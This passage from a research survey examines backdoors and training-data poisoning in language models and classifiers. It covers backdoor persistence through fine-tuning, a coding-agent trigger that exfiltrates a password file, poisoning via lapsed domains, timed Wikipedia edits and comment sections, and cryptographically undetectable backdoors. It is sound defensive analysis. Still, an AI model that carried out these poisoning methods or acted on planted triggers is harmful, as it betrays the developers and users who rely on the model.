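Rare words make such side effects less likely. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. If "cf" doesn't appear in the kitchen firm's reviews, fine-tuning will hardly alter its list. Kurita and colleagues gave each trigger word a list similar to those for words strongly associated with positive reviews, such as "great". As the user's classifier learned to associate "great" with positive reviews, it could learn the same association for "cf".

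Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a formula that applies to any trigger. Let the backdoor loss be a number that is low when the model readily gives the attacker's output. One small step of clean fine-tuning changes it by approximately

−η (b · c)

Here η is the step size, b lists how steeply the backdoor loss rises as each weight increases, and c lists the same for the user's own loss. The dot product b · c multiplies the two entries for each weight and adds up the results.

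Suppose a model has only two weights and c is (2, 0), so the user's training changes only the first weight. If b is (0, 3), the backdoor depends only on the second weight, b · c is zero, and the step doesn't change the backdoor. If b is (−1, 3), b · c is −2, so the backdoor loss rises by 2η and the backdoor weakens. If b · c were positive, the user's training would strengthen the backdoor. The formula describes only one small step, and the slopes change over thousands of steps, so it can't predict the final result.

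Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on where it is in the network. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), normal fine-tuning removes backdoors in the higher layers, close to the output, but has little effect on those in the first layers.

### Experiments on current language models

Zhan and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive when a developer turns somebody else's model into a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands to fix software. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 this way, starting from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

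The trigger was a short comment in the code the agent was reading, and the output the attacker wanted was a command that would send them a file of passwords and keys. An attacker could put such a comment in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it. The developer in the experiment fine-tuned the model on clean examples of solved tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to how well it does on the tasks it attempts. Zhan and colleagues also tried a strengthened backdoor, trained so that clean fine-tuning would be less likely to erase it.

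| Attack success rate | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 30 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, as released | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Strengthened backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning | 22% | 76% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, a better result for users than those from 2020. Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The models did not send the file on any of the 100 inputs without the trigger. A success rate of 7% may still be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files. If encounters with the trigger were independent, ten would give about an even chance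 of at least one theft.

However, these backdoors were not well hidden. The largest model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared it with the original would have noticed immediately. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks before, so their scores could not fall. The attacker also knew what kind of agent the developer was building, though not the developer's data.

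A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a particular word or comment. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses this kind of trigger to make a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before the user's message. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so a developer testing its accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

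Safety training has not reliably removed backdoors either. Zhan and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws into code when a trigger appeared. The backdoors remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan and colleagues also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which agents rewarded for completing tasks got better at them, but the attack success rate hardly changed.

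Training aimed at backdoors has done better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way of removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to disable the unknown backdoor as well. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In 15 experiments the original survived in full, and in 19 its trigger instead set off the behaviour the defender had planted. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed nearly all the survivors. The original's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs for which they report this step.

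An attacker can make this defence harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained up to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that no longer acted on it. They worked with one fairly small model, and they could confirm that a backdoor was gone only because they had planted it themselves. A user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether the treatment had worked.

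Quantising is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so it will probably preserve a strong backdoor too. Merging a backdoored model with a clean one, by combining their weights, may dilute the backdoor, but an attacker who expects the merge can prepare for it, as they can for fine-tuning.

### Have attackers used backdoored weights?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which people used a shared model after an attacker planted a backdoor in its weights. Researchers planted all the backdoors in the experiments above.

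*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to a real case. The researchers developed a test for backdoors triggered by a style of writing or a sentence structure rather than a particular word. They applied it to 49 popular language models on Hugging Face, judged that one had a high probability of containing a backdoor, and sent their evidence to the company. This is a serious suspicion, but it doesn't establish that anybody planted the behaviour. A test that wrongly flagged 2% of clean models would, on average, flag about one in 49, and a backdoor that arose in training without being planted could look similar.

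*CatchBackdoor* includes an earlier search of 200 Caffe Model Zoo models that estimated a person's age or gender. Most looked safe, but some had suspicious weaknesses. The test can't determine whether a weakness is natural or deliberate.

Searches for malicious code have found much clearer cases. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, whose attacks included stealing credentials and giving an outsider control of the computer. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more pieces of real malware in shared models. Like the fake Privacy Filter and the Mir2k models, these attacks ran as programs, so they are evidence that criminals use model hubs, but not that criminals use backdoored weights.

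### Rare or unseen?

One explanation for the lack of cases is that criminals who want money quickly have more dependable options, such as stealing a publishing token. Malware in a model repository can steal passwords as soon as somebody runs it. A backdoor in a complaint classifier earns the attacker nothing until they find out who is using the classifier, send it a trigger and have some way to profit from the mistake. By then, the user's own fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor.

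Cost does little to deter attackers. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), planting a backdoor in a small current model cost less than $2 and left its benchmark scores within normal variation. Agents also make backdoors more profitable, because a backdoored agent that can run commands can steal passwords much as ordinary malware does. If attackers have avoided backdooring weights mainly because the payoff was small, they now have less reason to avoid it.

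The other explanation is that backdoored models exist and nobody has noticed. Hubs are not set up to find them. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Hugging Face's scan looks for known malware, unsafe loading, problems with the file format and flaws in binary code. None of these checks would measure how the weights respond to a trigger.

Victims might not recognise an attack either. Unlike the malware in event-stream and LiteLLM, a backdoor in the weights has no side effects on other programs that would reveal it. If a trigger made the kitchen firm's classifier miss a complaint, the firm would probably count it among the one in ten messages that the classifier gets wrong anyway. A coding agent that sent away a file of passwords would be easier to notice if somebody was recording its commands, but an investigator might blame a malicious instruction in text the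 agent had read and not suspect the model.

Searches of weights have also been far too small to show that backdoors are rare. Even if the 49 models in *CLIBE* had been a random sample and a perfect test had found no backdoors in them, up to about 6% of models could still have had one. The lack of cases is better evidence about criminals who attack many people at once, because using a trigger often would give victims more chances to notice a pattern. It is weak evidence about an attacker willing to wait for one valuable target, as the intruders at Juniper may have been.

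## Poisoned public datasets

When an attacker poisons training data, developers who train on it build the backdoor into their own models without knowing it, so the attacker doesn't have to get people to download a model with a backdoor already in its weights. In Lohn's example of the altered frog pictures, the researchers could change the dataset as they liked, but a real attacker would first have to get the pictures into it.

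Most research on poisoning does not examine whether an outsider could get chosen material into a training dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this with the datasets behind large models.

### Lists of links

Many picture datasets list the web addresses of pictures instead of including the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for instance, has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Sharing only the addresses saves storage and avoids copyright and privacy problems. Developers training on LAION-400M have to download each picture from the website that hosts it, perhaps years after the makers compiled the list, and they get whatever is at that address by then.

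An attacker can take over some of these websites cheaply, because their owners only rent their domain names (the "example.com" part of an address). If an owner stops paying, somebody else can rent the name. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year.

Older datasets were more exposed. Lapsed domains had hosted 0.7% of the pictures in LAION-400M, from 2021, and 6.5% of those in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. But even a new dataset could be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought lapsed domains that had hosted 0.1% of its pictures.

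The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker takes over the domains, so the researchers checked whether anyone was still downloading them. They rented six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and answered each with a "not found" error. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack on their own computers. They chose pictures that already had suitable captions, because the captions are stored in the list and an attacker can't change them. The pictures were on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, before training a model on the dataset. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and a similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

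The researchers found no sign that anybody had done this in practice. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now showed different pictures. In a dataset of 3.3 million pictures they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the about four million domains that hosted at least one changed picture.

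### Snapshots on a schedule

Other datasets include their content but take it from pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia doesn't let developers collect its articles with automated programs, and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if Wikipedia copies an article before they do, the vandalism stays in the snapshot, and developers may train on it long after the live article is corrected.

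At the time of the study, Wikipedia began a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and copied the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when Wikipedia would copy a given article. About a third of corrections took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that well-timed edits could have put false material into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot.

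The researchers made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep an attacker well below the 6.5% estimate. The median estimate for other languages was higher, at 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers who work in those languages also often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

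### What the dataset makers changed

The researchers proposed that lists of links include a hash of each picture, so that a developer's software could discard any picture that had changed since the makers listed it. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after they first announced the problem did not include hashes.

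Checking hashes can also reject harmless pictures, because resizing a picture changes its hash just as replacing it does. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A developer who kept only the pictures whose hashes matched would have lost more than 60% of those still available, most of them presumably harmless.

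Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from an edit timed at random. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back while trusted volunteers corrected it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that volunteers undo half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as much in the snapshot as waiting five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

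Both solutions are hard to apply to Common Crawl's archive of web pages, because it has no trusted originals to compare the pages with and no editors to correct them.

### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would therefore need more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of training data.

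About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The table compares this result with the number of documents an attacker would have needed if success had required poisoning 0.1% of the data, the share in an earlier experiment. It assumes that each model was trained on the standard 20 tokens per weight and that each poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, the average in the study.

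| Weights in the model | Tokens of training data | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

Because an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, poisoning the largest model takes the same work as poisoning the smallest. It would take about 22 times as much if the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. A larger dataset also probably offers more places to insert the documents.

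Adding 20 times as much clean text doesn't stop the poison from working, likely in part because, as in fine-tuning, the clean text almost never contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution.

The backdoor they planted made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure in a model that has only learned to continue text and can't yet follow instructions. The backdoor could disrupt a service but wouldn't steal anything.

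In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for one that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The chatbot experiment is more relevant to a firm that fine-tunes a model on a public dataset. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the researchers mixed them with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. If somebody had planted enough fake reviews in the kitchen firm's dataset, collecting more genuine ones would probably not have helped. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples taught a language model to treat a chosen phrase as negative.

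The study leaves several questions open. A more complicated behaviour, such as making a coding agent send away passwords, might need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion weights, fewer than the average model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. All the experiments began with the poisoned documents already in the training data.

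### From a comment section to a training dataset

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public dataset for training language models, so it is a small target for someone who wants to get documents into that data. Most of the other documents come from ordinary web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't control.

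Researchers estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page in Common Crawl would end up in a training dataset. They broke the route into steps and measured the share that got through each one.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules about length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
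| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes an automatic quality rating | 47.1% |
| All five steps | 0.13% |

The last figure is the product of the other five. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to target about 190,000 (250 divided by 0.0013). That is too many to do by hand, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible for programs that post comments automatically.

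Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail at once because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments. But the estimate assumes that every comment section accepts the attacker's comment. In the researchers' larger sample, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account, and some of those sites will have moderators or spam filters. The researchers replaced existing comments in archived copies of pages rather than posting on real websites. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, so other developers' filters could give a different result.

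A more serious problem is that the number 250 comes from a different kind of attack. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words and were surrounded by the ordinary text of the page. 250 such comments would total about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens of poison in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The calculation shows that getting text into 250 training documents is affordable, but nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

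The same method also ruled out advertisements as a way to poison Common Crawl. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl stores each page before its advertisements load. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages fully, they found no advertiser's text that a crawler would have picked up.

### Deliberate poison on the web

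Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks and found none. Since then, some people have begun to poison web data openly to protest against AI companies that collect it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of three of the protesters' tools. Individual developers make these tools and publish them for any website owner to use, whereas Lohn expected the main threat to come from governments.

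One of the tools, Poison Fountain, is a service that produces text and code with deliberate mistakes. A website owner can set up a site to send this material to crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training data. The other two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are "tarpits" that trap crawlers in an endless maze of automatically generated pages. Their purpose is to waste the crawlers' time, so any harm to a model would be a side effect.

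The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from eight websites that people on Reddit had named as running such tools. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three of them: 14 from Poison Fountain, 495 from the Nepenthes maze and 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit. Each site belonged to the tool's own developer. The researchers found no copies from the one other site in the group that ran Poison Fountain, so there is little sign so far that the tool's output is spreading through other people's websites.

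Researchers collected or generated about 2,000 documents from each tool and ran them through filters used by the makers of public web-text datasets, such as FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, to see how much would survive.

| Share that survives the filters for | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
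| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the three sets of filters more often than ordinary pages did, largely because it is in English and most of the web isn't. When the filters removed it, it was mostly because of its format. Much of it looks like technical documentation, and the FineWeb filters removed genuine documentation even more often.

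The result for program code was worse. The filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The researchers checked a sample of the poisoned code by hand and found mistakes in about two-thirds of it, both before and after filtering. These filters work on files from public code repositories, so the result applies only if somebody uploads the poisoned code to one.

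Small formatting details could greatly affect whether pages passed the FineWeb filters. The blogger's tarpit did unusually well, so the researchers copied its page layout and filled it with their own generated text. With a full stop at the end of each paragraph, 91.9% of the pages passed, compared with 16.4% without it.

The researchers also looked for tarpit pages in FineWeb. In two batches totaling over 443 million documents, they found one Nepenthes page, which mentioned "the Red Sox against the Dutch". FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages of the maze in those two batches, and the researchers had expected about one to get through, based on their tests.

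These findings are good evidence that deliberately generated junk can reach a released training dataset, but the researchers didn't train any models on it, so the findings don't show that it has harmed one. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain are far fewer than Souly and colleagues' threshold of 250, though that threshold may not apply because the documents contain assorted mistakes rather than a repeated trigger.

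### Data that looks harmless

A careful reader could have spotted the mistakes in Poison Fountain's code, but in other cases there may be nothing to find. Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises and re-examines it.

In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They fine-tune a second model, the "student", on thousands of these lists. The lists include neither the instruction about cats nor any mention of animals, but training on them makes the student more likely to answer "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

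Researchers are still working out how this happens. One proposal is that the model's outputs are linked internally, so that a preference for the word "cat" slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, and learning those numbers shifts the student towards "cat". Another group traced the effect to the points in the lists where teacher and student would have produced different digits. When the group did not train the student on those digits, the effect disappeared.

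Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of changing all its weights. If the add-on was too small or too large, the preference barely transferred, and when they trained all the weights, it didn't transfer at all. The effect also depended on giving the student similar instructions in training and in use. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it was given the same standard introduction as in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). Without that introduction, the figure fell to 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

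An attacker would therefore have to know or guess a lot about how the developer trains and uses the model. That makes subliminal learning a poor method of attack for now, and passing on a fondness for wolves is much less serious than planting a backdoor. But LoRA is popular, and a developer who keeps a model's standard introduction throughout would meet the second condition without trying. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using the company's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so it is unclear whether the explanation based on LoRA applies to those results.

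The experiment matters for dataset inspection even if attackers never use the method. The filter worked as designed, keeping only numbers, and the preference still got through. A developer could have read every line of the dataset without finding a reason to reject it. To spot the problem, the developer would have needed a record of which model produced the numbers and what instructions it had.

### How much filtering and later training remove

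Developers can reply that they rarely release a model trained only on raw web text. They filter the text, sometimes have another model rewrite it, and then train their own model further on cleaner examples. The experiments support part of this reply.

Rewriting text removes most crude poison. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase web pages containing several kinds of poison. Passages of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, and a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

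Later training on clean data also reduced the effect of poisoning. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. It fell to 54.0% after the researchers trained the model on clean conversations to make it an assistant. An assistant whose data had never contained the comments scored 51.3%, and with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the difference could easily be due to chance.

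Larger models lost more of the effect. The smallest, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If the trend continues, the much larger models that people use would keep even less, though the largest in the experiment had only 1.3 billion weights. The result may not carry over to backdoors, since these comments had no trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that gibberish backdoors did survive the training that produces an assistant, in models of up to 7 billion weights. Developers who download a raw model to fine-tune it also don't benefit from assistant training, because they get the model before that training happens.

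The filters hardly distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones. Once software had extracted the text, they removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their natural comments. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues ran three published poisoning attacks through filters, the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

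Because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, removing most of them still makes an attack harder. If a filter lets through one poisoned page in 18, the attacker has to post 18 times as many. That could make the attack hopeless for somebody typing comments by hand, but an automated program would mainly have to run longer.

The objection is right that most poison disappears, at least in these tests, but an attacker needs only a little of it to survive. There is still no demonstration of the whole route, from a public web page through a developer's filters and assistant training to a working backdoor in a finished model. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown this, and neither of the 2026 studies of web data shows it.

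Better filters would look at where text comes from and whether it is correct. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the rest of a page, or compare copies of the page from different dates and distrust recent additions. Removing all comments would completely block poisoning through comments, but would also discard useful ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend excluding websites that people have publicly identified as running poisoning tools, and checking that code works before training on it. Excluding known sites takes little effort, but it helps only against people who announce that they are running these tools.

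## Whether hidden behaviour can be found, or honest training proved

Lohn's fifth premise is that corruption is hard to detect, which could mean three things. If it means nobody has checked, a company or government can pay somebody to do so. If it means checking costs more than most users can afford, researchers can look for a cheaper way. If it means no check could succeed, users have to rely on something other than inspection.

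Some of the problems in earlier sections went unnoticed only because nobody had checked. Very few people had reported flaws in tools for loading models before Digregorio and colleagues found six. Reproducing a quantised model exactly requires some computing time and records that are currently missing. Finding a backdoor in a model's weights is the problem most likely to be impossible, and mathematicians and a large government programme have both worked on it since 2021.

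### Searching for a trigger

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences of five tokens. A tester who tried a billion of them per second would need about ten million years. The tester would also have to recognise the attacker's output, which is easy if the model insults people but not if it mislabels one complaint as "other".

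Attackers can make the search for a backdoor's trigger longer. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that need several triggers at once in different parts of the prompt. If a backdoor needs two five-token triggers, there are about 10⁴⁷ combinations. Other backdoors respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing, so there is no fixed phrase to find.

However, most backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A tester may therefore find a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. Many methods depend on this. They change the input slightly, measure whether the change makes some suspicious output more likely, and keep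 the changes that do.

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can also build a trigger with no near misses. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

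The company can do this with a digital signature, which publishers also use to approve files. It treats each input as two parts, a message and a space for a signature, and adds a small component to the classifier that uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message. The component overrides the classifier's ordinary answer only when the signature is valid. Anyone with the private key can therefore sign any application and get the result they want.

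A picture can easily hold a digital signature. A common type of signature has 512 binary digits, and a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 brightness values. The attacker could store the signature by changing the last binary digit of at most 512 of those values, which nobody would see.

Goldwasser and colleagues first consider an examiner who can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't see the weights. They assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If they do exist, no efficient method lets the examiner find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every signature. The result applies to any classifier.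 Catching one fraudulent application wouldn't help the bank find others, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

An examiner with the weights has a better chance of recognising the added component, because this construction does not disguise it, but still could not produce an input that activates it. For some signature schemes, the component fits into a network only four layers deep, so it need not make a large model any deeper. The proof does not show whether anyone would notice it in practice among billions of weights.

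### When the examiner can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from an examiner who has all the weights. This proof covers only certain simple networks. One type classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂ · x + b₂)) + …

Each g is a list of random numbers that the trainer draws at the start and never changes. Training adjusts only the w's, which determine how much each term counts.

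A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers, k, and draws the g's so that every g · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 0.6), or −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the total does too, and this reverses the classification.

To anyone who doesn't know k, the g's look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can distinguish them from random numbers, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same problems. The result holds even if the examiner has the training data and the random numbers. A similar construction, for another simple type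 of network, depends instead on the assumed difficulty of finding a hidden cluster of connections in a random graph.

These networks have only one layer between input and output, and training does not change the random numbers in it. Developers of modern models normally train every layer, and nobody has proved that this backdoor would survive that training. Its key, k, is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get it.

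A more serious weakness came to light later. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) explain in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can fool the lattice-based network at least as effectively as its trainer can. So although the backdoor is undetectable, it gives the attacker no advantage over anyone else.

### Later constructions

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction gives the trainer an advantage and works for deep networks. The first layer must use fixed random weights to reduce the input to fewer numbers. The later layers must neither greatly magnify small differences nor erase them, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer keeps a secret list of numbers that, when added to any input, changes the input a lot but the output very little. In a small test on pictures of clothing, the network's output for an altered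 picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its output for the original picture than to its output for a different boot.

Even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner, because the weights of honest and backdoored networks follow nearly the same probability distribution. For a network that reduces n numbers to m, the difference is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives 0.1, so the examiner could do only slightly better than guessing. Honest networks of this type also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but finding a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoor is mostly the dishonest trainer's knowledge of how to produce such pairs, which nobody can read from the weights.

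*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends Goldwasser and colleagues' method to modern image classifiers and claims a formal guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable. In one test, the trigger made the backdoored classifier label 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean classifier. On ordinary pictures, the backdoored classifier was 91% accurate and the clean one 94%. That gap casts some doubt on the guarantee, because anyone who trained an honest version could measure it. A user who had only the backdoored classifier would have no reason to find 91% suspicious.

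Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction for language models that uses program obfuscation, which cryptographically scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. The construction is far too slow to use. It also assumes that honest models contain obfuscated parts, so an examiner who found such a part in an ordinary model would have good reason to be suspicious.

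Some models are therefore impossible to check, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept. Nobody has proved that this is true of the kind of language model that the kitchen firm downloads, or that every backdoor in such a model can be found.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to stop a backdoor from working without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. If the backdoor is triggered by a signature stored in the last binary digits of a picture, the noise would spoil that signature.

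The noise must be larger than the attacker's change to the input, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or store the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives some damage. The defence also suits pictures better than text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

Further training is less promising against a careful attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary training never changes its weights. The kitchen firm would notice such a model at once, since fine-tuning would teach it nothing about complaints. But most natural versions of the signature component resist training even without this rebuilding, so an attacker could leave the rest of the model trainable.

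An operator can also monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Some worked even though the researchers had built them from general examples that didn't contain the trigger. The researchers had backdoored the models themselves, so a different kind of backdoor might produce different internal activity.

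Detecting hidden behaviour may not make it possible to stop it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing the features that did control it could stop the model from changing language. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, which made these features much easier to find.

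### The TrojAI programme

The largest practical test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and called backdoors "trojans". IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian.

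Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The US standards institute, NIST, and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams used some of the models to develop detectors, which NIST then ran on models the teams had never seen. The detectors had to judge a finished model without its training data, much as a user who has downloaded one would.

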